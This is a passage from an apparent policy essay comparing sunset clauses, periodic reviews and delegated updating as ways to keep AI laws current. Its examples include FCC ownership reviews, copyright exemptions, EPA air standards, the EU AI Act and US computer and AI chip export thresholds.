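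Something other than the sunset laws probably explains much of the difference. The paper compares how states changed after adopting a law with how other states changed over the same period. It also compares each adopting state with a composite of other states that had followed a similar path before adoption. Both methods can go wrong if something unrelated to the law changes the adopting state's economy. Alaska and Texas, for example, both adopted sunset laws in 1977, the year the trans-Alaska oil pipeline opened and shortly before oil prices more than doubled. Unless the comparisons fully accounted for oil, the estimated effect of sunset reviews could include part of the oil boom.

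When Jones and Quandt excluded states without a good match as a check, the average effect became "meaningfully smaller", which suggests that a few states produced the largest estimates. Some groups of adopting states had small or even negative results. The evidence for end dates on regulations, the closest equivalent to an end date on a compute threshold, comes from only four states. Tennessee had the largest estimated gain of the four, about $3,000 per person.

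The paper concludes that sunset laws work when expiry is a credible threat. It recommends requiring legislators to vote to keep a rule, with no automatic extensions, and continuing regular reviews after the first round has dealt with the most obvious waste. This makes sense, because an agency that expects automatic renewal has little reason to prepare a serious case. But the threat stays credible only if lawmakers sometimes let rules expire, and they may let a useful one expire. Section 702 was extended repeatedly, which would have given an agency every reason to expect another extension until the House let the power lapse.

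### End dates for AI laws

Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that AI statutes should have end dates. They say that laws written for current technology, such as those using compute thresholds, tend to stay in place after the technology changes. With a sunset clause, supporters of a rule would have to show that it reduces risk. They also admit that legislators probably won't do the patient work this requires, such as paying for evaluations and revising earlier decisions. This is a serious problem for their proposal, because a legislature too impatient to repair a permanent law may be no better at deciding whether to renew a temporary one.

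Utah provides the most encouraging example so far. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024 and was set to expire a year later. It required certain businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI, and it set up a state office to study AI policy. In 2025 the legislature extended the act to July 2027 and also revised it, narrowing the disclosure duty so that professionals such as doctors have to volunteer the information only in high-risk interactions. But Utah's legislature meets every year and one party has a large majority in both chambers, so nobody could easily hold up the renewal to win concessions on other issues.

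Sponsors of AI bills in Congress have proposed much longer terms. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test the most advanced AI systems under a programme that ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. Senator Ted Cruz proposed a 12-year programme that would let companies apply for exemptions from federal rules while they test AI products. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Unlike the end of the testing programme, the end of the ban would have allowed more regulation, since states would have regained their powers if Congress did nothing.

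Other proposals for AI laws suggest sunset terms of two to five years. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, a threshold set at today's largest run would be 21 times too low to single out the largest models after two years, and about 2,000 times too low after five. Even if growth slowed considerably, a five-year term would be too long to keep a compute threshold accurate.

A two-year limit would suit the number better but would often be too short to judge the law. The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. A two-year sunset clause would have ended those duties just before the Commission could enforce them. The two years could instead start when enforcement begins, but lawmakers usually have to start work on a renewal months before the deadline, so they might have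 only a year of incident reports. If there were few reports, it would be hard to tell whether the law was working or developers were not reporting incidents.

The threshold and the duties need different end dates. Lawmakers could have the threshold expire after 18 months or two years and the duties after five years or more. They would also have to specify what happens if they don't renew or replace the threshold in time. If it expired with nothing in its place, nobody would know which developers had to comply. A default threshold, such as a tenth of the largest known training run, would be safer, although that measure has problems of its own. A default would also stop opponents from ending the duties by blocking a new threshold.

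If a whole AI law lapsed, ordinary law would still cover some of the harm AI causes. Dickinson and Frazier argue that courts can use existing rules on negligence, defective products and defamation when AI injures someone. But these rules mainly apply after the injury. If California let its frontier AI law expire, developers would no longer have a duty under that law to publish a safety framework or report a serious incident, and employees would lose its whistleblower protections. Officials could then miss a warning that would have helped them prevent the next incident.

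Transition rules like those for Section 702 could keep existing duties in force for a year after the end date. They would need to cover new models too, since the most advanced models could improve a lot in that year. Restoring a lapsed reporting duty later can't undo everything that happens in the meantime. If a developer publishes the parameters of a dangerous model while no law requires it to assess the risk, people who have downloaded them can keep using the model after the law returns.

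## Periodic review

A rule under periodic review stays in force even if a vote fails or the reviewers run late, whereas a law with a sunset clause can lapse. This protects useful rules, but it also leaves outdated ones in force if the reviewers do nothing.

A review clause specifies when the review is due, what question it must answer, which body must answer it, and what that body may do with the answer. Some bodies can change the rule themselves, while others can only advise a legislature, which may ignore the advice.

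### Thirty years of media ownership reviews

Since the 1940s the FCC has limited how many stations one company may own, originally in part because frequencies were scarce. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress loosened some of these limits and told the FCC to review the rest every two years. In 2004 Congress changed the interval to four years. The FCC must decide whether each rule is still "necessary in the public interest as the result of competition", and must repeal or modify any rule that no longer serves the public interest. The U.S. Supreme Court has said the process should keep rules from surviving "simply through inertia". The Eighth Circuit appeals court quoted that phrase in its 2025 decision in *Zimmer Radio of Mid-Missouri, Inc. v. FCC*.

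The table measures delay from the year in a review's name to the year of the FCC's order. It leaves out 2000, when the FCC had just finished the 1998 review.

| Review | Order | Delay | Changes that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2000 | 2 years | The FCC loosened its limit on owning two television networks. A court struck down the ban on owning a cable system and a television station in the same area. |
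| 2002 | 2003 | 1 year | The FCC adopted a new way to define local radio markets. Courts blocked most of its other changes. |
| 2006 | 2008 | 2 years | None of importance |
| 2010 | 2016 | 6 years | The FCC merged this review with the next one. |
| 2014 | 2016 | 2 years | Almost none at first. In 2017 the FCC reconsidered, ended two bans on owning different media in one area, and loosened the local television limits. |
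| 2018 | 2023 | 5 years | Almost none by the FCC. A court struck down part of the local television rule in 2025. |
| 2022 | Vote due December 2026 | 4 years | Not yet decided |

The six completed reviews took an average of three years longer than their names imply. Through these reviews, three bans ended permanently, including one that a court struck down after the FCC had decided to keep it. The caps on how many radio stations a company may own in one market have not changed since Congress set them in 1996.

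Court challenges, as well as slow reviewers, delayed changes to old rules such as the ban on owning a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same area. The FCC adopted the ban in 1975 and concluded in 2003 that a blanket ban no longer served the public interest. It tried to set looser limits instead, but the Prometheus Radio Project, a group that supports community radio, challenged the order. In 2004 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, the Third Circuit, agreed that the FCC could drop the blanket ban but found that it had not justified the new limits. The FCC tried again in 2008, and the court threw out that version in 2011 because the FCC had not given the public proper notice.

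In 2017 the FCC repealed the ban. Two years later the Third Circuit restored it, ruling that the FCC had not adequately examined how its changes would affect station ownership by women and minorities. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in April 2021. The FCC had asked for evidence on ownership and received little. The justices held that the agency could make a reasonable prediction from the data it had and did not need to commission its own studies.

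The ban therefore ended 18 years after the FCC first judged it outdated. The FCC's review had allowed it to identify the problem early, but each attempt to fix it led to another lawsuit, and the same court heard nearly all of them. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Vacates Portions of Local Television Ownership Rule*, the 2025 case was the first time in more than 20 years that a different appeals court had decided a substantive challenge to a review.

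### The review that "changed almost nothing"

The FCC opened its 2018 review in December of that year and collected comments until 2019. It asked for new comments in June 2021, after the Supreme Court's decision, and then took no action for two years. The National Association of Broadcasters asked a federal court to compel a decision, and in September 2023 the court gave the FCC 90 days to finish or explain itself. The FCC issued its order that December, five years after opening the review, and the Eighth Circuit wrote that the order "changed almost nothing."

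The FCC kept its limits partly by defining the market narrowly. It counted only other broadcasters as broadcasters' competitors, leaving out streaming services such as Netflix and Spotify. Station owners pointed out that the share of people aged 12 and over who listened to online audio each month had risen from 5% in 2000 to 75% in 2023. More than three in four households subscribed to at least one of the three largest video services. The FCC replied that only broadcast radio was both free and available without the internet, and that an estimated 14.46 million Americans could not get fixed internet service at standard speed.

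The judges accepted this definition with some reluctance. "Writing from a blank slate, we might have viewed the marketplace differently", they wrote, but the FCC had considered the evidence and given a rational explanation. They also upheld the radio caps. The FCC had to explain why it was keeping limits, but it did not need a new reason for each number every four years.

A television rule did less well. It barred a company from owning two of the four most popular stations in a local market, and the FCC had changed its explanation for the number four over the years:

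1. In 1999 it said the top four stations usually had a local newscast, while lower-ranked stations often had little local news.
2. By 2016 it relied on a gap in audience share between the fourth and fifth stations.
3. In 2023 it conceded that the gap had disappeared. It now argued that there were still four major networks, that the top four stations were still the likeliest to produce local news, and that a merger between two of them would often create a dominant company.

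The court found no good evidence for any of the 2023 arguments. The FCC had not shown that the four networks' stations were generally the top four. Its only real support for the claim about local news was a study cited in its 2003 report. In more than 50 markets, the leading station had a larger audience than the third and fourth combined, so a merger of those two would not have created a dominant company. The judges struck down the rule but delayed the ruling's effect for 90 days in case the FCC could find better support in the existing record.

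The different results suggest that courts can add to a review by catching factual claims that lack evidence. The top-four rule depended on specific claims that anyone could check, so the judges could see that the evidence was missing. The market definition depended on how much weight to give free access and local programming, the kind of choice judges usually leave to an agency.

In the same decision, the Eighth Circuit held that the 1996 law lets the FCC loosen a rule during a review but not tighten it, which conflicts with a 2004 Third Circuit ruling. The FCC had tightened a rule in its 2023 order by closing a loophole that let a company put a second major network on a low-power station or an extra digital channel. A similar limit on reviews of AI rules would be a serious handicap, because officials could raise a compute threshold as the largest training runs grew but could not lower it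 when smaller models became dangerous.

### A new majority and a new answer

The FCC opened its 2022 review a year before it finished the 2018 one. It published its questions in a September 2025 notice, *2022 Quadrennial Regulatory Review*, and has scheduled a vote for 17 December 2026. The next review is also due this year.

The draft order would turn the local ownership limits into "baselines" that the FCC could let a company exceed if a deal served the public interest. The FCC would also consider competition from streaming when judging such deals, according to *FCC Outlines 'More Flexible Approach' in Approving Broadcast Ownership Transactions* (Butts, 2026). The order would remove the separate limits on AM and FM stations but keep the rule on owning two television networks. It is "almost certain to pass", according to *FCC Will Vote on Ownership Rules in December* (McLane, 2026), because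 the FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, supports it and has a Republican majority.

The FCC's membership changed between 2023 and 2026, but streaming was already competing with television in 2023. *Federal Court Vacates Portions of Local Television Ownership Rule* reports that Carr, who had dissented from the 2023 order, later said the top-four rule "does not match marketplace realities". Similarly, the FCC kept most of its limits in 2016, then loosened several of them the next year under a new chair. The "necessary in the public interest" test is broad enough that officials can examine the same market and reach opposite conclusions.

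The largest recent change to the ownership rules happened outside the scheduled reviews. In August 2026 the FCC voted 2–1 to repeal the national cap, which stopped one company's stations from reaching more than 39% of the television audience. The FCC (2026) cited "seismic changes in the modern media marketplace". Congress had set the figure in 2004 and excluded it from the reviews held every four years. Critics said the FCC had no power to remove the cap, but the Republican commissioners dismissed that claim, according to Law360's *FCC Lifts 39% Broadcast Ownership Cap In Controversial Vote*.

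### Copyright exemptions that expire

In 1998 Congress made it illegal to break a digital lock, such as the encryption on a movie disc, even for someone with a lawful reason to use the contents. To keep the ban from blocking too many lawful uses, Congress told the Librarian of Congress to consider exemptions every three years on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The ban is permanent, but each exemption expires unless the Librarian grants it again.

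This deadline has worked much better than the FCC's. The Librarian completed nine rounds between 2000 and 2024, and the longest delay was nine months. The exemptions adopted in 2006 were due to end in October 2009, but the next set was not ready until July 2010, so the Librarian extended the old ones until then. Without new exemptions or an extension, people who relied on an exemption would have been breaking the law.

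Exemptions have also expired when their supporters did not make a new case for them. In 2000 and 2003, the Librarian of Congress let people unlock the secret lists of websites that filtering programs block, so that they could study and criticise the lists. Supporters offered no new evidence in 2006, so the exemption ended.

The same process can remove an exemption people still need. Exemptions granted in 2006 and 2010 let owners unlock their mobile phones to switch networks. In 2012 the Librarian refused to renew the exemption for newly bought phones, partly because companies were already selling many phones unlocked. Congress restored it in 2014, after more than 114,000 people signed a petition against the decision.

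Since 2018 the Copyright Office has used a shorter procedure for renewals. Supporters state that they still need an exemption, and the Register normally recommends renewing it if nobody presents a serious objection. This saves users from proving the same case every three years, but officials now look less closely at whether the facts have changed.

### Air quality and the five-year deadline

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six common air pollutants every five years. The EPA has to set each limit at the level needed to protect public health "with an adequate margin of safety", and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that it cannot consider cost when doing so. A committee of seven outside scientists reviews the evidence and recommends changes. The EPA can reject the committee's advice but has to explain why.

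The agency has usually missed its deadlines, and it took 30 years to change its limit on lead in air. The 1978 limit of 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre was based on a target for the amount of lead in children's blood, but later research found damage to intelligence at much lower blood levels. Six review dates passed without a new limit. An environmental group in Missouri sued in 2004, a court set a timetable, and in 2008 the EPA cut the limit by 90%, to 0.15.

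The group could sue because the Clean Air Act allows anyone to take the EPA to court for missing a deadline set in the act. The judge does not have to decide how much delay is reasonable. Broadcasters who wanted the FCC to finish its review had a harder task, because the 1996 law sets how often the reviews must happen but not when each must end. They had to ask for an order that courts reserve for very long delays.

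A lawsuit can force the EPA to finish a review, but the scientists' advice has more influence on what the review decides. In 2006 the committee recommended lowering the annual limit on fine particles, which can lodge deep in the lungs, from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 13 or 14. The EPA kept it at 15. In 2009 a federal appeals court sent the decision back because the agency had not adequately explained why that level was safe. The EPA lowered the limit to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024.

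Political appointees still have a lot of control over the process, and an expert panel helps only if officials cannot easily replace it when they dislike its advice. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed every member of the scientific committee, and that November the EPA asked a court to throw out the 2024 limit it had been defending.

### What explains the different records

| | Media ownership | Copyright exemptions | Air quality |
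|---|---|---|---|
| Review interval | 2 years, then 4 | 3 years | 5 years |
| If nobody acts | The limits stay | The exemptions end | The limits stay |
| Enforcing the deadline | A court may step in after a very long delay | Expiry usually makes a lawsuit unnecessary | Anyone can sue over a missed date |
| Outside scientific panel | No | No | Yes |
| Longest delay | 6 years | 9 months | Decades, for lead |

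The best explanation for why the copyright reviews finish nearly on time is that the rules expire. Officials at the FCC and the EPA could put off a difficult decision and leave the old limits in place, but the Librarian could not. Court-enforced deadlines are a weaker substitute because someone has to notice the delay and pay for a lawsuit, but they did force the EPA to replace a 30-year-old lead limit.

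Neither feature makes the reviewers follow the evidence. The air quality reviewers followed it more closely because their question was narrower and the agency had to answer a panel's advice. Three examples are too few to separate these causes completely. Station ownership also divides the two American parties as few copyright exemptions do, so the FCC's reviews might have been slow and contested under any timetable.

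The copyright approach would be risky in an AI law if the duties expired, because a late review would leave fewer models covered. Lawmakers could instead make exemptions expire. For example, if regulators exempted developers of small models from safety testing, the exemption could end after three years unless someone showed that those models were still harmless. If the review ran late, the developers would have to test their models.

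### Review clauses in EU digital law

The EU adopted eight major laws on the digital economy between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, and nearly all of them require regular reviews, usually every three to five years. An academic comparison of the eight texts checks how well each law can adapt, using 14 criteria in four groups:

- Monitoring: whether regulators must collect data on the law's effects, receive it in real time and get it in a form computers can process.
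- Triggers: whether the law names indicators that should prompt a change, sets review dates and makes the reviews compulsory.
- Means of change: whether a change needs a full new law, what the Commission can alter by itself, which parts are open to change and whether rules can become both stricter and looser.
- Learning: whether an expert body proposes changes, who else can start a revision, whether outsiders have a say and whether someone must assess the likely effects first.

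The eight laws did well on review dates and duties to collect data, but much worse on features that would let a reviewer see when something had gone wrong. Only the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, gives regulators nearly live data. Only the AI Act and the Chips Act, which supports semiconductor production, set out detailed measures for judging whether the law works. The Commission alone can start a formal revision of any of the eight.

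The comparison also criticises the Chips Act and the Cyber Resilience Act because their review clauses do not mention proposals to amend the law. This omission matters less than the criticism suggests, since the EU treaties let the Commission propose new legislation at any time. A larger limitation is that the comparison examines only what the laws require, not whether officials carry out the reviews or act on them. The oldest of the eight laws dates from May 2022, so there is only a short record to study.

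### The AI Act's timetable

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on matters including transparency duties and whether the system of supervision works. It must also review the whole act by August 2029 and every four years from then on.

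The EU AI Act requires a yearly review of its lists of uses, which change fairly slowly. This duty does not cover the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the number that ages fastest, although the Commission can change it without a new law. The wider review comes five years after the act took effect, which is too long for a compute threshold, just as a five-year sunset clause would be.

Two of the yearly assessments had fallen due by August 2026. The list of banned practices changed that summer, but through an amendment outside the timetable. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, bans AI systems intended to create sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers mentioned the duty to keep the list under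 review, but they justified the ban by the spread of "nudification" apps and did not say whether the Commission had completed its 2025 assessment.

Public pressure probably mattered more than the review schedule. In January 2026 users of xAI's chatbot Grok had caused an international scandal by generating sexualised images of real people. The episode suggests that legislators can update an AI law quickly when the harm is visible and few people defend it. It gives less reason to expect a quick response to slower changes, such as a threshold that gradually stops indicating which models are dangerous.

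### Late standards and postponed duties

The same amendment was mainly meant to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, most of which would have applied from 2 August 2026. These duties are broad. For instance, a developer must make a system accurate and secure, but the act leaves much of the technical detail to standards. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies.

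The drafters assumed these standards would be ready in time. The European standards bodies missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second that August. Many national authorities were also late to set up the offices that would supervise companies and check their systems. The European Parliament and Council concluded that the delays had made compliance "heavier than expected".

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses, and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers signed the final amendment on 8 July 2026, 25 days before the original deadline. By then, careful companies had spent money preparing for duties that were postponed, which gave an advantage to companies that had waited.

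The false premise here was about institutions, and advances in AI did not make it false. A scheduled review would have come too late, because the first general one was three years away. A better clause would have tied the start date of the duties to the publication of the standards from the beginning, with a final date so that the standards bodies could not delay the law forever. The Commission proposed a similar arrangement in 2025, after the deadlines had passed.

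Reopening a law to fix one problem also opens the rest of it to negotiation. The amendment, for example, weakened a separate duty on AI training for staff. Companies previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understand it sufficiently, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding. The stated reason was the burden on companies, especially small ones.

EU governments can go to court to enforce a deadline against the Commission. Sweden sued it for missing a December 2013 deadline to set criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals, and an EU court ruled in 2015 that the Commission had broken the law. But the case took more than a year, and a missed AI review would reach court only if someone cared enough to sue.

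### California's yearly advice

California's SB 53 requires more frequent reviews than the AI Act's general review provision, but gives the reviewer less power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Those definitions contain the 10^26 FLOP threshold and the $500 million revenue test, so the review covers the parts of the law most likely to go out of date.

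The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and consult companies, academics and open-source developers. It must also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law applies. These criteria are sensible, but they favour training compute over tests of what a model can do. The department could recommend keeping a familiar compute threshold because it is convenient, even as it becomes a worse guide to danger.

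The department sends its nonbinding recommendations to the legislature, which can pass a bill, reject the advice or never discuss it. California's legislature meets every year, so it could act on a good recommendation within months. But it could also ignore that recommendation every year without giving a reason, whereas the EPA must explain why when it rejects its scientists' advice. If the legislature's committees had to hold a hearing and publish a reply, the threshold might not improve, but voters and developers would at least know why the old one remained.

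## Updating by an agency or executive

With delegated updating, the legislature sets the aim and the limits, and officials can change a number, a list or a test themselves. By contrast, California's technology department can tell legislators that a compute threshold is out of date, but only the legislators can change it.

The power to update a rule may cover only the number in it or also the measure, meaning the quantity the number refers to. Lowering the British moped limit from 50cc to 40cc would have changed the number. Ministers changed the measure when they replaced engine size with design speed. Officials who can change only the number can keep a rule current while its measure still works, but they can do little once the measure stops working.

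### A speed limit for exported computers

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is an American limit on exports of fast computers. In the 1990s a company needed a licence to sell a computer above a certain speed to countries that might use it to develop weapons. Speed was measured in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), which engineers calculated from a machine's design rather than by timing the machine on a real task. The rule was based on the assumptions that a computer with a higher score was more useful to a weapons designer and that buyers could not easily get the same power elsewhere.

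From 1996 the government sorted countries into four groups. Western Europe and Japan could buy any computer, while Iran, Iraq and North Korea could buy practically none. Most of the argument was about the third group, some 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. The table gives the highest score a computer could have and still be exported to this group without a licence. It draws on *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for Congress, and on the audits described below. The first two rows show the general limit that applied before the groups existed.

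| Announced | Military buyers | Civilian buyers | End of the wait imposed by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 (starting level) | 195 | 195 | No wait yet |
| 1993–94 | 1,500 | 1,500 | No wait yet |
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 | No wait yet |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 | January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | March 2001 |
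| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

Presidents therefore kept the limit up to date. They raised it seven times, by a factor of almost a thousand in total.

Congress added the wait in a defence act of November 1997, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above a set score to the third group. If any of several departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise the notification level, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report. The report had to cover whether other countries sold such machines, every military use for them, and the effect of those uses on national security.

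The 180-day delay applied only to the notification level, so the licence limit could rise sooner. *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, raised the licence limit to 28,000 on 13 October 2000. Exporters still had to notify the department about machines above 12,500 until 26 February 2001. By then President Clinton had already told Congress about the next rise, to 85,000. That rise took effect on 20 March, so the notification level stayed at 28,000 for 22 days.

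In 1999 the administration had promised to review the limits every six months, but the wait before a change took effect was also six months, so a new limit would be due for review again about when it took effect. Computer makers asked Congress to cut the wait to 30 days. In October 2000 Congress cut it to 60 days, and the rise to 85,000 was the first increase under the shorter wait.

### What the auditors found

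The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the reasons for these changes several times. Its *Export Controls* (1998) reviewed the change that took effect in January 1996. Officials had relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control and that 7,000-MTOPS computers would be too by 1997. GAO found no empirical evidence for either conclusion. The study was also supposed to assess what countries such as China could do with the computers, but its main author said the government lacked the data.

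Officials went ahead without assessing the threat themselves. They set the civilian limit at the study's figure of 7,000, but could not explain why they chose 2,000 for military buyers when the study had concluded that anything below 4,000 was uncontrollable. Export licences for computers fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was military or civilian, which was particularly difficult in China. Companies sent several computers to Russia and China without the required licences, including 17 to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In June 1998, two and a half years after the change, the Energy Department finished a study of how such machines could help foreign nuclear programmes, which found that China had the most to gain.

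By 2000 the measure itself was failing. Engineers could link ordinary computers into a cluster that worked on one problem, and each computer in it could be legal to export. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. Government experts and industry representatives told the auditors that MTOPS was "outdated and invalid" for deciding which computers needed a licence. The measure depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory.

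The 1997 act had at least required the President to give reasons, so the auditors could check them. The August 2000 report to Congress covered only 22 of 172 known military uses for computers up to the new limit, and it did not address what any of those uses would mean for American security.

The rise to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 had a more obvious fault. The President's report predicted that servers containing 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, with a score close to that figure, would be widely available early that year, and it named ten companies that would make them. GAO's auditors contacted all ten and reported in *Export Controls* (2002) that only Unisys was making one. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make them. The forecast had come from the computer industry, whose lobbying group had asked for the rise in a letter. Commerce officials said they did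 no formal study of foreign supply because industry had made its case informally.

The limit rose almost sevenfold, from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, mainly because officials now treated a server with 32 processors as an ordinary commercial product. Faster chips explain little of the increase. When officials chose 28,000, they expected a processor of 6,100 MTOPS that autumn, and a machine with four of them would score about 24,000. A single Itanium scored only slightly more than that processor, at 6,500.

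GAO's own position was somewhat awkward. In 2000 it called the controls ineffective because clusters could get around them, yet in 2002 it objected to relaxing them. The State Department replied that clusters had made it impossible to control fast computers. GAO answered that a cluster is easier to build than to run, and an October 2001 Defense Department analysis also found that a cluster could not match a single powerful machine. This is a good reason to doubt the State Department's view, but it doesn't prove that 190,000 was the wrong limit, only that the President had not done the work to justify it.

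Raising the limit also could not stop dangerous uses from becoming possible on ordinary computers, a problem that compute thresholds share. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter plane, with a computer of 958 MTOPS. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. A limit low enough to keep 958 MTOPS from a foreign aircraft designer would have covered computers in nearly every office in the world. Officials raised the limit to avoid this, but the older military uses did not become less dangerous as the machines became common.

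### Ten years to change the measure

The Stanford study concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was becoming a poor basis for export controls. The government replaced MTOPS on 24 April 2006, after raising the control threshold five more times.

One reason for the delay was the wording of the 1997 act. The U.S. Code's *Export Approvals for High Performance Computers* shows that the act named MTOPS and let the President set "a new composite theoretical performance level", meaning a level measured in MTOPS. In 2002 the Commerce Secretary told GAO that "statutory change is needed to replace or eliminate the MTOPS control metric". The House voted 217 to 207 in May 2003 against repealing the relevant part of the act.

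The executive then changed the measure anyway. In December 2005, the United States and the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed on a new formula. In February 2006, the President sent Congress the kind of report the act required for changing the number, but this report set the limit in a new unit. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, put the formula into effect. The statute still refers to the old measure. Either its wording was less of a barrier than the Commerce Secretary believed, or officials went further than Congress had allowed and nobody stopped them.

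Disagreement about what should replace MTOPS probably mattered as much as the law. A Commerce advisory committee had examined three alternatives by 2000, and none dealt with clusters. Some proposals also needed more confidential data from manufacturers than MTOPS did.

The new measure, called adjusted peak performance, counts only the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific work. The old score also counted simpler operations that cheap processors had started to perform for video and sound, which could overstate a machine's scientific power by up to a factor of two. The formula multiplies a machine's speed by 0.9 if the machine uses vector processors, which handle whole lists of numbers at once, and by 0.3 otherwise. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second, which vector machines reached at 0.83 trillion actual operations a second and other machines at 2.5 trillion.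 The BIS rule describes 0.3 as a rough approximation, but the weights focused the limit on the specialised computers that mattered most to weapons laboratories.

When officials changed the unit, they also had to find every other figure that depended on it. For several lesser limits, they looked for a chip whose old score matched the limit, calculated its score under the new formula and rounded up. One limit of 6 MTOPS, which applied to countries accused of supporting terrorism, matched the Intel 386, a processor from the mid-1980s. Officials also found that a figure of 500 MTOPS in a section on licence reviews had been "repeatedly overlooked" while the main limit rose above it, even though the agency had full power to update both.

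Once the government had a working measure, it could go back to changing the limit. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* raised the limit again after a presidential report in June 2016.

### AI chips

Officials had more freedom with the controls on AI chips, because Congress had not written a unit of performance into the law behind them. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of chips that reached two limits. The first was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked with. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992. The second limit was a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips.

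The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections and much the same processing power. Like the FS1-E moped, these chips were designed around the exact wording of a rule. The slower connections made it harder to train a model on thousands of chips at once, but not hard enough to achieve what the government wanted.

After a year, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and kept the processing score, now called total processing performance (TPP). It also added a test of performance density, which divides the score by the chip's area. Without that test, a company could have split a powerful chip into several smaller ones, each below the limit, much as buyers had once linked small computers into clusters.

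Manufacturers adapted again by making chips with far less processing power but fast memory. Such chips are poor for training large models but good for running them, which was becoming more important as developers used more inference compute. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its main chip of this kind to China, but the government relented that summer.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) made a large change to how BIS reviews licence applications without changing the definition of a controlled chip. BIS had presumed it would refuse licences to sell advanced chips to China. It now considers some applications case by case, if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which BIS gives as an example, scores about 15,800, more than three times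 the 4,800 limit. Nvidia still needs a licence to sell it to China, but now has a chance of getting one.

The latest revision, from November 2026, deals with customers who use chips without owning them. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in another country without any chip entering China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total (about 760 H200s). The rule adds up the power of linked data centres that share their work, which regulators never found a way to do for clusters under the MTOPS controls. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule just by spreading the chips over several buildings.

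BIS changed its measure in one year, compared with more than ten for MTOPS. This pace was necessary because chip makers can redesign a product about as quickly, but it also made the rules hard to follow. In January 2025 BIS adopted the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some AI models. It announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally remove most of it until November 2026. In the meantime companies could not be sure which older requirements had survived. As *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains, BIS had to issue guidance in May 2026 to confirm one of them, a licence requirement for sales to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China.

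### The EU's unused power

The AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power over the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which covers a growing number of ordinary models as training runs get larger. Article 51(3) tells the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does this through a delegated act, the EU form of delegated updating:

1. The Commission consults experts from the member states and drafts the change.
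2. It adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit.
3. Either body can block the act within three months, and can extend that period by another three. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members to do so, and the Council needs a qualified majority.
4. If neither objects, the act becomes law.

The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power. It lasts for an initial five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

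The longest possible wait for objections is about as long as the original wait for MTOPS. The largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, or roughly double in six months, so a new threshold would be somewhat out of date when it took effect. The present problem is much larger, since the largest publicly known training run is 50 times the current threshold.

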